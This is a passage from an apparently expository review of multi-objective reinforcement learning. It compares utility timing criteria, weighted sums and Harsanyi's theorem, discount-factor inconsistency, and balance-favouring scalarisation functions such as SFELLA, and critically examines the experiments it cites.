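|---|---|---|---|
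| Worker 1 (skill 0.75) | 17.5 | 6.25 | 2.5 |
| Worker 2 (skill 0.60) | 28 | 10 | 4 |
| Worker 3 (skill 0.20) | 56 | 20 | 8 |

Each worker's dose is a separate objective. The utility functions are sigmoids, S-shaped curves that stay near 1 while a dose is well below a limit, equal 0.5 at the limit and fall towards 0 above it. The daily limit is 25 and the monthly limit is 400:

daily utility = Σᵢ 1 / (1 + exp(0.5 × (doseᵢ − 25)))

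monthly utility = Σᵢ 1 / (1 + exp(0.02 × (totalᵢ − 400)))

RSR uses the daily function. ESR applies the monthly function to each month's totals, and SER applies it to the average totals over many months. The researchers trained one algorithm for each criterion: EUPG for ESR, NLPPO for SER and a deep Q-network, which estimates the future reward of each action, for RSR. None of these algorithms could handle a combined objective that multiplied the three utilities, so for that the researchers used an evolution strategy, which tries random changes to the policy's parameters and moves towards those that score well.

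The algorithms learned different schedules:

- Under ESR, the workers swapped tasks so that all three had monthly totals near 400, though they sometimes exceeded the daily limit.
- Under SER, workers 1 and 2 rotated and stayed below the monthly limit on average, while worker 3, the least experienced, was sacrificed to the most toxic work.
- Under RSR, the workers mostly stayed on the tasks that matched their skill.
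- Under the combined objective, the workers swapped occasionally, but worker 3 did the most toxic task even more often than under SER.

Mertens and colleagues read the sacrifice as a warning that the company needs more workers or better protection. The doses support this, since no schedule can keep all three workers below about 406 a month. But the researchers also describe the workers as safe under the RSR schedule, and worker 1 would absorb about 525 a month if everyone always did the task that matched their skill.

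The experiment is weaker evidence that SER and ESR call for different schedules. Without noise, a fixed schedule gives the same totals every month, so the two criteria give it the same score. Three simple schedules score as follows:

| Schedule | Monthly totals | Monthly utility | Average daily utility | Combined objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal totals | 406, 406, 406 | 1.40 | 2.7 | 5.3 |
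| Tasks matched to skill | 525, 300, 240 | 1.92 | 2.98 | 10.9 |
| Worker 3 always on task 1 | 188, 120, 1,680 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 7.9 |

The ESR algorithm learned something close to equal totals, although sacrificing worker 3 scores higher on the ESR criterion. The evolution strategy favoured sacrificing worker 3, although matching tasks to skill scores higher on the combined objective. Some of the differences that Mertens and colleagues attribute to the criteria may therefore come from the algorithms. They used only three random seeds and present the experiment as an illustration.

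The sacrifice comes mainly from the shape of the utility function, so changing the timescale would not fix it. The function adds up the workers' utilities, so two healthy workers can make up for a third who is badly poisoned. Once worker 3 is far above the limit, their utility is almost 0, and a further dose barely lowers it.

### Several timescales in one problem

The broader argument of Mertens and colleagues doesn't depend on those schedules. A toxin can injure someone in a day, build up over a month or cause damage over years, and a responsible employer has to prevent all three. They also describe a company whose costs depend on its average delivery time, but which can get bad reviews after a few very long waits. In their radiation therapy example, each session must spare the healthy organs, while the total dose must be high enough to kill the tumour.

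They write that researchers had not yet optimised for several timescales at once, but Kim and colleagues had already covered part of this gap two months earlier. Their objective applies one set of functions to each run's return, averages the results and then applies another function to the averages:

u_average(E[u_run(**G**)])

The researchers tested it on a simulated four-legged robot that earns separate rewards for moving in two perpendicular directions. The utility function for each run rewarded large returns more than proportionally, so committing to one direction scored higher than splitting movement between both. When the researchers added the average results, the robot always chose the same direction. When they added the logarithms of the averages, which favours balance, it chose one direction in 67% of runs and the other in 33%.

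This objective has no separate place for effects within a step, but a designer can add them as extra rewards, as with successor features. The designer can then write the combined toxicity objective in this form, but still could not apply the training algorithm of Kim and colleagues to it directly. The algorithm requires the outer function to be concave, meaning that a guaranteed outcome is worth at least as much as a gamble with the same average, and the combined toxicity objective does not meet this condition.

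## Weighted sums and what they miss

Once the designer knows when the utility function applies, they have to choose its form. The most common choice is a weighted sum, also called linear scalarisation: the designer multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. The weights are usually positive and add up to 1. If the delivery robot's owner puts weight w on task, the formula is

u = w × task + (1 − w) × care

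### Why designers use weighted sums

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes linear functions as by far the most popular choice for multi-objective Markov decision processes. One reason is convenience. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the designer only has to merge the rewards at each step, and any standard single-reward algorithm can then train the agent. An ordinary Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions always has a best policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state, so the agent doesn't need to randomize its actions or keep a record of past rewards.

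Sometimes a weighted sum also describes the goal accurately. In an example from Hayes and colleagues, the objectives are amounts of goods to buy or sell on an open market. The weights are the prices, and the sum is the money gained or spent. The robot's owner has no prices for deliveries and collisions, so they need another reason to add the scores.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi provided one in 1955. He wanted to know how a society should combine its members' preferences, but his theorem also applies to an agent's objectives. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, states it for reinforcement learning, with three premises:

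- Each objective's ranking of uncertain prospects obeys the expected-utility axioms: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity.
- The merged ranking obeys the same axioms.
- Pareto indifference: if two prospects are equally good on every objective, they are equally good in the merged ranking.

If these hold, the merged value of any prospect p must be

V(p) = c + w₁V₁(p) + … + wₙVₙ(p)

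where Vᵢ is the expected utility on objective i, and the constant c and the weights are the same for every prospect.

The delivery robot shows why. Suppose an engineer builds a policy called Even that returns exactly (5.5, 5.5) every day. The daily coin toss between Fast and Careful also averages 5.5 on both objectives. If each objective ranks policies by their expected score, Even and the coin toss are equally good on both, so the owner must be indifferent between them. The expected-utility axioms also make the utility of the coin toss the average of the utilities of Fast and Careful. Therefore

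u(5.5, 5.5) = ½u(10, 1) + ½u(1, 10)

The same argument applies to every gamble between every pair of outcomes. The utility must therefore change at a constant rate along any straight line between two score vectors, and only a weighted sum plus a constant does that.

*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) sketches a more general proof using linear algebra. Each objective's utilities for all possible outcomes form a row of numbers, and so do the merged ranking's utilities. Pareto indifference means that if a shift in probabilities leaves every objective's expected utility unchanged, it also leaves the merged utility unchanged. The merged row must then be a weighted sum of the other rows plus a constant. Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, but later economists found several correct ones.

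The theorem does not determine the weights, which can be negative. Pitis accepts negative weights because they let the merged ranking go against the wishes of a sociopath when everyone else is indifferent. To guarantee positive weights, the designer can require that a prospect ranks higher whenever it is better on one objective and no worse on the others. The theorem applies to utilities, which may differ from raw scores. If the robot's tenth delivery is worth less than its first, the designer has to convert deliveries into utility before adding them to other objectives.

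Any other way of merging these utilities has to break one of the premises. The owner who judges by the lower of the two scores breaks a different one depending on how they apply the rule. If they apply it to each run (ESR), Even scores 5.5 and the coin toss scores 1, which violates Pareto indifference. If they apply it to the average over many runs (SER), both score 5.5, which violates independence. Fast and Careful each score 1, so independence implies that a coin toss between them is no better than either.

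### Which premises critics reject

*Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) separates the debate about the theorem's ethical meaning from the debate about fairness. In the fairness debate, Peter Diamond rejected independence for the merged ranking. Suppose two people have equal claims to a single dose of medicine. Giving it to either person may be equally good, but many people think tossing a coin is fairer than just picking one. Marc Fleurbaey instead limits the Pareto principle when outcomes are uncertain, because a gamble can offer everyone a reasonable prospect in advance and still be certain to leave someone badly off.

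Amartya Sen and John Weymark argued that the utilities in the theorem represent only preferences over gambles, so adding them up is not the same as adding up people's wellbeing. This distinction matters less to a designer who only wants a formula that reproduces a ranking.

The other premises matter less to the result. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) shows that, for a finite group, the merged ranking still follows expected total utility when continuity and completeness are dropped, although the utilities may no longer be single numbers. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that small violations of the Pareto condition still give a rule close to a weighted sum. A designer who wants something very different from a weighted sum must therefore give up independence or substantially violate the Pareto condition.

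Pitis points out that the theorem also assumes everyone uses the same probabilities. It fails if, for example, a building manager thinks collisions are rare and a visitor thinks they are common. The designer can evaluate everyone's preferences with the agent's probabilities, but the results may differ from what those people would choose for themselves.

### When objectives interact

Harsanyi's premises can be hard to check for one person with several goals. Multi-attribute utility theory, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in a 1976 textbook, offers a more direct test called additive independence. Two objectives are additively independent if a person cares only about how likely each score is on each objective, not about which scores occur together.

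Bacchus and Grove (2013), in *Graphical models for preference and utility*, state the main result. The objectives are additively independent if and only if the utility function has the form

u(x, y) = f(x) + g(y)

To see why, compare two coin tosses. One gives (x, y) or (x₀, y₀), and the other gives (x, y₀) or (x₀, y). Both offer an even chance of x or x₀ and an even chance of y or y₀, so the person must be indifferent between them:

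u(x, y) + u(x₀, y₀) = u(x, y₀) + u(x₀, y)

Moving u(x₀, y₀) to the right leaves one term that depends only on x and others that depend only on y. The functions f and g may be curves, so a weighted sum of raw scores also requires both to be straight lines.

The robot's owner can apply the test by comparing the usual coin toss between (10, 1) and (1, 10) with a coin toss between (10, 10) and (1, 1). With equal weights, a weighted sum gives both gambles 5.5, and they also tie under any other weights. But an owner who thinks a rough day cancels out the benefit of many deliveries may prefer the second gamble for its chance of a perfect day, while an owner who wants to avoid days when everything goes wrong may prefer the first.

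Bacchus and Grove give an example about health and wealth. A person assigns a utility of 5 to having both, 2 to health alone, 1 to wealth alone and 0 to neither. If all four outcomes are equally likely, the expected utility is 2. If the person has an even chance of both or neither, it is 2.5, although the chances of being healthy and of being wealthy are still 50% each. With h and w equal to 1 for having health and wealth and 0 otherwise, the utility is

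u = 2h + w + 2hw

A weighted sum cannot include the last term, which makes each good more valuable in combination with the other. This person prefers a higher chance of health whatever their wealth, so the objectives still meet a weaker condition called utility independence. In *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences*, Keeney derived more general formulas from this condition, with the additive formula as a special case.

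Real preferences can fail the test in the other direction. Von Winterfeldt (1976), in *Experimental Tests of Independence Assumptions for Risky Multiattribute Preferences*, asked people to compare even-chance gambles for gasoline and ground beef. People tended to prefer gambles with balanced outcomes to those with extreme ones, even when the chances of each amount of gasoline and beef were the same. For example, someone with this preference would rather win gasoline on heads and beef on tails than win both on heads and nothing on tails. The preference persisted when von Winterfeldt changed the instructions and the way people answered. But people also tended to favour any gamble they had earlier matched to a standard one, so their statements of indifference were not fully reliable.

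Weighted sums may still be good approximations. Von Winterfeldt reviews earlier experiments without risk, in which weighted sums usually correlated with people's overall judgments in the 0.80s, and often in the 0.90s. One explanation is that a weighted sum can closely imitate many other functions if more of each attribute is always better and the judgments contain some error. However, a weighted sum can correlate highly with people's judgments across many options and still rank a different option first. A learning algorithm searches for the policy with the highest score, so one badly misjudged policy can produce the wrong behaviour.

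### Why no weights select Middle

The robot's Middle policy is an example of a first choice that weighted sums always miss. With weight w on task and 1 − w on care, the three policies score:

- Fast: 10w + (1 − w) = 1 + 9w
- Middle: 5w + 5(1 − w) = 5
- Careful: w + 10(1 − w) = 10 − 9w

For any w, the scores of Fast and Careful add up to 11, so at least one of them is 5.5 or more. Middle always scores 5, so no weights make it the best of the three. It therefore lies outside the convex hull, which is the set of policies that are best for at least one weighted sum.

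Changing the units does not help, since multiplying a score by a constant has the same effect as changing its weight. Improving Middle to (6, 6) would bring it into the convex hull, but it would be the unique winner only for w between 4/9 and 5/9.

In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025), Shah and Jeewa measured how much this matters in a standard test problem, where an agent steers a submarine towards treasure. More valuable treasures are farther away, and the agent loses a point for each step. The Pareto front contains ten solutions and curves inwards, so those between the two ends lie outside the convex hull. They trained the agent with 11 settings of the weights and repeated the experiment ten times. The weighted sum found only the two extremes, the nearest treasure and the most distant one. Pareto Q-learning, which keeps a set of non-dominated options instead of adding the scores,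 found nine of the ten solutions.

Hypervolume, a common measure of quality, barely reflected the difference. It is the size of the region of score vectors that the solutions dominate, down to a fixed reference point. The two extremes alone reached about 778, compared with 802 for the full front. A designer who looked only at hypervolume could conclude that the weighted sum had found nearly the whole front, even though it had missed every compromise.

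### What mixed policies add

The proof about Middle assumes that the robot can't choose at random. If it can, the coin toss between Fast and Careful dominates Middle under SER. More generally, a robot that picks Fast with probability p has the value vector

(1 + 9p, 10 − 9p)

These vectors form a straight line from Careful to Fast, which fills the gap where Middle used to be.

In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning: Convexity, Stationarity and Pareto Optimality*, Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) proved that the set of achievable value vectors is convex if the agent may use any policy that gives each action a fixed probability in each state. A convex set contains the straight line between any two of its points. The result covers tasks with finitely many states and actions, no fixed end and discounted rewards. In these tasks, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the values,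 though some of the weights may be zero. Researchers had long thought that the set might not be convex even when the agent randomises its actions in each state, but its convexity also follows from older work on constrained Markov decision processes.

But a solver may not return a policy even if it is best for some weights. With equal weights, Fast, Careful and every mixture of them score exactly 5.5. An owner who wants the even mixture can't specify it through the weights, because a solver can correctly return any of the tied policies. If the owner raises the weight on task to 0.51, Fast scores 5.59 and Careful 5.41, so the only best policy is Fast every day. At 0.49, the only best policy is Careful every day.

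Lu and colleagues give this as one of two reasons why algorithms based on weighted sums find so few compromises. The other is that most such algorithms favour deterministic policies. As a remedy, they add a bonus to every objective equal to α times the entropy of the agent's choice of action. Entropy measures randomness and is highest when all actions are equally likely. The bonus makes the front curve outwards, so that each set of positive weights has one best value vector and a small change in the weights changes that vector only slightly.

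For a robot that chooses only between Fast and Careful at the start of the day, the best probability of Fast becomes

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(18w − 9) / α))

With α = 1, the robot picks Fast on 50% of days when w is 0.5 and on about 54% when w is 0.51, instead of jumping to 100%.

An algorithm called CAPQL uses this bonus. In tests on four simulated walking and running robots, it performed better than two earlier methods based on weighted sums and varied less between training runs. But the bonus also changes the goal, because the agent is now partly optimising for randomness. On a one-legged robot, this lowered performance when α was as high as 0.8.

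A designer who knows the desired mixture can avoid the bonus by finding the deterministic policies first and mixing them afterwards, though this still depends on SER. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) studies an agent that minimises several long-run average costs for a user who always prefers a lower cost if the others stay the same. It proves that the best policy mixes no more deterministic policies than there are objectives, so two are enough for two objectives. Weighted sums can find these policies even when they can't express the owner's preference between the mixtures.

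### Objectives with different discount factors

The standard model applies one discount factor to every objective. But the owner may care mostly about today's deliveries, while caring about damage to the building almost equally whenever it happens. Pitis shows that a weighted sum can then produce a plan that the agent never carries out.

His example is an agent that chooses every day between work and play. A day of play earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, so future play quickly loses value. A day of work earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two discounted totals with equal weights gives:

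| Plan | Value from play | Value from work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 0.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But the next day the agent faces the same choice with the same numbers, so it plays and postpones work again. It ends up playing forever, which is the worst of the four plans.

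Pitis proves an impossibility theorem by adding dynamic consistency to Harsanyi's premises. Dynamic consistency means that the agent's preferences today about tomorrow's actions match the preferences it will have tomorrow. He also assumes that the method must work for any combination of individual preferences, that every objective has some influence, and that the agent has at least three policies, none of them a mixture of the other two. No merged ranking can meet all these conditions if it depends only on the current state and future behaviour.

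The proof compares two ways of calculating the same number. Suppose a change in tomorrow's plan raises the value of play by a and the value of work by b, as measured tomorrow. If the agent discounts each objective separately and then adds them, today's merged value rises by

w₁γ₁a + w₂γ₂b

If it adds them first and then applies a merged discount factor γ, the value rises by

γ(w₁a + w₂b)

These can agree for every a and b only if γ equals both γ₁ and γ₂. In the example, γ would have to equal both 0.5 and 0.9. There is no conflict when all the objectives share one discount factor, and Pitis regards his results as justifying weighted sums in that case.

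In other cases, he lets the weights depend on the past. The agent stores one extra number yᵢ for each objective, starting at 1. After every step it multiplies yᵢ by γᵢ/γ, and it uses wᵢyᵢ as the current weight. This expands the state far less than recording the full history would, since that expansion can grow exponentially with the history's length.

With a merged discount factor of 0.9, the weight on work stays at 1 while the weight on play falls to about 0.56 on the second day. Play is then worth 0.5 × 0.56 = 0.28, less than the 0.3 from work. The agent therefore plays once and works from then on, as it planned.

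The theorem doesn't determine the merged discount factor. Pitis suggests the highest individual factor as one option but treats the choice as an ethical question. The fixed plan also raises an ethical problem, because the agent follows the first day's preferences on every later day. If the agent serves people over many years, those who arrive later may not want to follow the original plan.

Pitis therefore proposes historical discounting, which gradually replaces the inherited weights with new ones. He tested it in a version of the example where the agent slowly comes to value occasional play. When the agent kept 90% of the inherited weights at each step, it played once, worked for 14 steps and then played every tenth step. By the first day's standards, this was worth 3.105, only slightly less than the 3.200 from playing once and then working forever.

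### Tuning the weights by hand

Engineers often choose weights by trial and error. Wind farm operators, for example, use their experience to set the weights on power output and wear. Language-model developers also often fix the weights on their rewards before training.

This process can mislead an engineer working on the delivery robot. As they raise the weight on task from 0.1 to 0.4, the robot stays Careful, and when they try 0.6, it switches to Fast. They could reasonably conclude that no compromise exists, even though Middle is one.

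Hayes and colleagues warn that a policy found this way can look acceptable and still be arbitrarily far from the best one. They also object that the engineer ends up making decisions that belong to other people. A government, for example, should decide how much flood risk to accept from a reservoir in return for more power, but the engineer settles this by choosing a weight and guessing its effect. Hayes and colleagues would rather show the people responsible a set of policies and let them compare the results.

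Trying more weights does not necessarily produce more solutions. In a second task, Shah and Jeewa trained an agent to collect three kinds of objects, using 64 settings of the weights. The weighted sum found at most 14 different solutions, so most of the training runs added nothing new. It still found more than the non-linear function that Shah and Jeewa tested. Pareto Q-learning did not work on this task because it stores values for every combination of state and action, and the larger number of combinations was too much for it to handle.

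An engineer who relies on weights can space them more carefully. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) shows that evenly spaced weights can produce nearly identical policies while covering the extremes poorly. Near an extreme, a small change can multiply an objective's weight. Going from 0.01 to 0.05 makes it five times as large, while going from 0.50 to 0.54 increases it by only 8%. The paper's method, PALM, therefore spaces the weights mainly by their ratios. In an illustration with three objectives and 48 weight settings, PALM covered every possible set of weights to within a chosen tolerance, while random and evenly spaced settings left gaps.

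## Functions that favour balanced results

A weighted sum never ranks Middle first, whatever the weights. An owner who wants Middle needs a function that gives extra credit for balance, and several families of functions do. We assume here that the robot's returns don't vary from run to run, so applying the function to each run and averaging the results gives the same value as applying it to the average return.

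### Maximin and leximin

Maximin judges a policy by its lowest score:

u = min(x₁, …, xₙ)

Maximin judges each policy by its lowest score, as the owner who chose Middle did. It suits an owner who thinks that success on one objective can't make up for failure on another. Because maximin ignores all the other scores, policies worth (5, 5) and (9, 5) tie, and a learning algorithm may return the first even though the second dominates it.

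Leximin breaks such ties by sorting each policy's scores from lowest to highest, comparing the lowest scores first, and moving on to the next-lowest only if they are equal. It therefore ranks (9, 5) above (5, 5). But no gain in the other scores can make up for a lower worst score, so (5, 5) ranks above (100, 4.9). If scores vary continuously, no function that assigns each policy a single number can represent the leximin ranking.

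### Distance from an ideal point

The Chebyshev function measures how far a policy falls short of a reference point z, which usually combines the best value on each objective:

distance = max(w₁|x₁ − z₁|, …, wₙ|xₙ − zₙ|)

The policy with the smallest distance is chosen, which keeps the largest weighted shortfall small. With z = (10, 10) and both weights set to 1, the distances are 9 for Fast, 5 for Middle and 9 for Careful, so Middle is chosen. The owner can still set priorities through the weights. With 0.9 on task and 0.1 on care, the distances become 0.9, 4.5 and 8.1, and Fast is chosen.

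Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé, in *Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, tested this function on the submarine task, where weighted sums miss the compromises. Their agent reached a larger part of the Pareto front with this function than with a weighted sum. The reference point isn't known in advance, so the agent uses the best value found so far on each objective plus a small constant.

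This moving reference point can change which policy the robot chooses. Suppose the robot discovers a policy called Sprint, worth (18, 0). The reference point becomes (18, 10), and the distances are 9 for Fast, 13 for Middle, 17 for Careful and 10 for Sprint. Discovering Sprint makes the robot switch from Middle to Fast, even though it doesn't use Sprint. In some environments, there is also no deterministic policy that is best from every state under a Chebyshev function.

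### Products and power means

The Nash product multiplies the scores:

u = x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ

Multiplying the scores gives 10 each for Fast and Careful and 25 for Middle. The product depends on proportional changes, so doubling one score exactly makes up for halving another. It fails when scores can be zero or negative. A single zero makes the whole product zero, and (−2, −3) gets 6, which beats the 4 of (2, 2). Finding the policy with the highest product can also be computationally hard.

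Power means form a wider family that contains the average, the Nash product's ranking and maximin:

u = ((x₁ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which ranks policies in the same order as the Nash product. With p = −1, it is the harmonic mean, and as p falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the minimum. A lower p means a stronger preference for balance, and Middle ranks first for any p below about 0.78. The owner has to choose p, and the scores must be positive when p is zero or less.

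Economists use the same family to describe attitudes to risk. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, borrow the version with constant relative risk aversion, in which each score contributes

(x^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ)

or ln(x) when γ = 1. Adding these contributions ranks policies as the power mean with p = 1 − γ does, so the logarithm again gives the Nash product.

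### Weights that depend on rank

A generalised Gini function is a weighted sum of the sorted scores, with the largest weight on the lowest:

u = w₁x₍₁₎ + … + wₙx₍ₙ₎, where x₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ x₍ₙ₎ and w₁ ≥ … ≥ wₙ

With a weight of 2/3 on the lower score and 1/3 on the higher, a point on the weaker objective counts twice as much as a point on the stronger one. Middle then scores 5, and the other two score 4. Middle ranks first whenever the weight on the lower score exceeds 5/9. Equal weights give the average, and weights of 1 and 0 give maximin. If scores come in fixed steps, weights that fall steeply enough from the lowest score to the highest reproduce leximin.

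The drawback is that the exchange rate depends only on which score is lower. A point of care is worth two deliveries whether the scores are (5.1, 4.9) or (10, 1), although most owners would worry more about the second case.

### Soft maximin

In *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022) looked for functions between maximin and a plain sum. They wanted an agent that can handle many objectives and avoids large losses on any of them, but still responds to gains. They also wanted zero to keep its meaning, so that the agent can compare an action with doing nothing. Most of their functions give no objective a special status, and whichever objective becomes strongly negative automatically gets priority.

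Each function transforms the scores one by one and adds the results:

- MORE (multi-objective reward exponentials), from earlier work by Rolf: f(x) = −exp(−x)
- ELA (exponential loss aversion): f(x) = 1 − exp(−x)
- SFELLA (split-function exp-log loss aversion): f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is positive, and 1 − exp(−x) otherwise
- LELA (linear-exponential loss aversion): f(x) = x + 1 − exp(−x)
- SEBA (squared error based alignment): f(x) = x for task objectives and −x² for safety objectives, whose scores must never be positive

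ELA is MORE plus a constant, so the two always rank policies the same way, but ELA gives a score of zero a utility of zero. Both have an upper limit, so they barely rise once a score is well above zero. SFELLA has no upper limit, although it rises more slowly as the score increases. LELA rises almost linearly when the score is high. SEBA treats safety separately and penalises large violations disproportionately.

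The exponential penalty makes large losses hard to offset. Under SFELLA, starting from zero on both objectives, 50 deliveries would offset a loss of at most 1.6 points of care, and 1,000 deliveries would offset only 2.1. In practice, the unit of the care score sets something close to a threshold, although Smith and colleagues present such functions as a way to avoid choosing one.

With many objectives, the penalty can also stop the agent from acting. If an action gains one point on each of nine objectives and loses two points on a tenth, its SFELLA score is about −0.15, so doing nothing scores higher. Smith and colleagues call this decision paralysis. They suggest that the agent ask a person for help when the non-linear function rules out an action that a plain sum would choose and no other usable plan exists.

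### Where the functions disagree

To show how the functions differ, suppose an engineer adds a policy called Brisk, with scores of (9, 4). It scores four points higher than Middle on task and one point lower on care. The Gini row uses weights of 2/3 and 1/3. The SEBA row counts care as a shortfall from 10 because SEBA does not accept positive safety scores.

| Function | Fast (10, 1) | Middle (5, 5) | Careful (1, 10) | Brisk (9, 4) |
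|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Leximin (sorted scores) | 1, 10 | 5, 5 | 1, 10 | 4, 9 |
| Chebyshev distance (lower is better) | 9 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| Nash product | 10 | 25 | 10 | 36 |
| Harmonic mean | 1.82 | 5.00 | 1.82 | 5.54 |
| Gini | 4.00 | 5.00 | 4.00 | 5.67 |
| MORE | −0.368 | −0.013 | −0.368 | −0.018 |
| ELA | 1.632 | 1.987 | 1.632 | 1.982 |
| SFELLA | 3.09 | 3.58 | 3.09 | 3.91 |
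| LELA | 12.63 | 11.99 | 12.63 | 14.98 |
| SEBA | −71 | −20 | 1 | −27 |

Of the three original policies, every function except LELA and SEBA ranks Middle first. LELA is nearly a plain sum at these scores, so it shares the weakness of weighted sums. SEBA ranks Careful first because it squares the care shortfall but not the task score.

Once Brisk is available, maximin, leximin, Chebyshev, MORE and ELA still rank Middle highest, while the Nash product, harmonic mean, Gini, SFELLA and LELA now rank Brisk highest. The owner can choose between these groups by deciding whether to give up one point of care for four more points of task when care is already the lower score.

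### Zero points and units

The functions respond differently to changes of unit and zero point. The next table shows which of the original three policies comes first under each function when the care score is multiplied by 10, and when 10 is added to it instead.

| Function | Care multiplied by 10 | 10 added to care |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin, leximin | Fast | Fast |
| Chebyshev | Careful | Middle |
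| Nash product | Middle | Fast |
| Harmonic mean | Fast | Fast |
| Gini | Careful | Fast |
| MORE, ELA | Fast | Fast |
| SFELLA | Middle | Fast |
| LELA | Careful | Fast |
| SEBA | Careful | Careful |

Changing the units of care does not change how the Nash product ranks policies, because multiplying care by 10 multiplies every policy's product by 10. Shifting the zero point does not affect the Chebyshev function, because the reference point moves with the scores. It does not affect SEBA here either, since SEBA counts care as a shortfall from the best value. No function that initially chooses Middle still chooses it in both columns.

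For positive scores, SFELLA gives the same ranking as the Nash product with 1 added to every score, because

ln(x₁ + 1) + ln(x₂ + 1) = ln((x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 1))

The added 1 makes this function sensitive to units. If both scores are divided by more than 15, Fast and Careful rank above Middle. MORE and ELA are also sensitive to units, because they behave like a sum when the scores are close to zero and like maximin when the scores are large.

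Smith and colleagues designed SFELLA for scores that mostly lie between −3 and 3, but the scores in their test environments varied much more. As future work, they suggest multiplying each objective by a constant so that its average distance from zero is 1. Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert write in their essay on open problems, *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, that some relative scale between the objectives is unavoidable.

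### SFELLA against a thresholded rival

Smith and colleagues tested the functions in four small grid worlds. In two of them, the agent delivers bottles and may drop one when it carries two. Dropped bottles break in one of these worlds, and the agent can pick them up in the other. In the third, the agent takes a shortcut through doors that it should close behind it. In the fourth, it has to push a box out of the way without trapping it in a corner.

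The agent received a task reward and a care reward, and it applied the function to the expected future reward for each objective. The researchers judged the agent by a separate performance score, which it did not receive during training or testing and which subtracted points for damage such as a broken bottle. They mainly compared SFELLA with a thresholded method that secures a set level of care before pursuing the task. The table gives average performance over 5,000 training runs, repeated 100 times. The last column, from the rescaling tests, gives results for a sum in which care counts 100 times as much.

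| Environment | SFELLA | Thresholded rival | Plain sum | Sum with care × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 6.54 | 1.81 | 1.48 | 6.05 |
| Doors | 4.38 | 3.87 | −0.47 | 3.95 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 27.99 | 27.09 | 28.76 | 27.42 |
| Box pushing | −10.29 | 10.76 | −14.97 | 10.86 |

SFELLA learned faster than the thresholded agent in three of the four environments. The gap was widest with breakable bottles, where the thresholded agent sometimes stalled during exploration because any action that would finish the task carried an unacceptable risk of dropping a bottle. SFELLA avoids this because it always gives the task some weight.

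To check that smoothness was the reason, the researchers rounded the care values before applying SFELLA. With breakable bottles, its score fell as the rounding got coarser, from 6.61 with multiples of 0.01 to 4.08 with multiples of 1 and 1.39 with multiples of 100.

After training, SFELLA performed as well as the competing method in three environments, but in box pushing it scored 4.36 against 40, so the claim of equal performance in Smith and colleagues' abstract does not hold there. Multiplying the care reward by 10 fixed this, which again shows how much the results depend on the units of the rewards.

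The evidence that SFELLA is robust to changes in reward scale is mixed. The researchers multiplied one reward at a time by 0.01, 0.1, 10 or 100, which gave 16 settings for each reward. When they rescaled the task reward, SFELLA did significantly better than the rival in 10 settings and worse in five. When they rescaled the care reward, it did better in six (they wrote five) and worse in two. They had predicted that SFELLA's advantage would be greatest when the scales changed, and concluded that the results contradicted this.

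The last column shows that a sum with a large enough weight on care outperformed the thresholded rival in all four environments during learning, by a wide margin with breakable bottles and slightly in the other three. After training, the two performed about equally well. These environments therefore do not show that a designer needs a non-linear function, though SFELLA did well in three of them without tuning, which is useful when nobody knows the right weight.

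### SFELLA against MORE

In a foraging test, an agent moved between a food tile and a drink tile, and collecting one resource used up some of the other. Agents using MORE and SFELLA behaved almost identically, spending 56.3% and 56.9% of the time on the drink tile. An agent using a plain sum settled on a single resource.

The researchers then added a gold tile. Gold never ran down, but collecting it used up food and drink. When a visit yielded 0.1 gold, both agents rarely visited the tile. When it yielded 1.6, the SFELLA agent spent 258 of the last 5,000 steps there, compared with 40 for the MORE agent. MORE has an upper limit, so once the agent had some gold, extra gold added almost nothing to its utility. Its visits even fell as the yield per visit rose.

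Smith and colleagues count this as a success for SFELLA, because the agent gained a lot while giving up little food and drink. However, the food and drink totals were both slightly positive when gold was worth little, and both became negative when it was valuable. MORE's indifference to gold is safer if food and drink stand for things the agent's owner needs to live, but SFELLA's behaviour is more sensible if they stand for minor conveniences.

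### Does human loss aversion justify these functions?

Smith and colleagues base their functions on loss aversion, people's tendency to try harder to avoid a loss than to get an equal gain. They argue that this tendency is adaptive, because a water shortage becomes more dangerous as it worsens. They also connect loss aversion to fairness, since many people would accept a smaller total if it were shared more equally.

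The water example is a good reason to use a curved function, but it doesn't depend on loss aversion. Water benefits an animal more when it is thirsty, whether or not its choices show loss aversion. A designer can check each objective by asking whether the first points matter more than later ones. They may for injuries avoided, but not for small amounts of money saved.

People's choices are weaker evidence, because what counts as a loss depends on the starting point. The owner could describe Middle's care score as five points above nothing or five points below perfect. Switching between these descriptions moves the zero point, which can change the policy that SFELLA ranks first, even though each policy still has the robot do the same things. An owner who noticed this would probably not want the choice of policy to depend on the wording.

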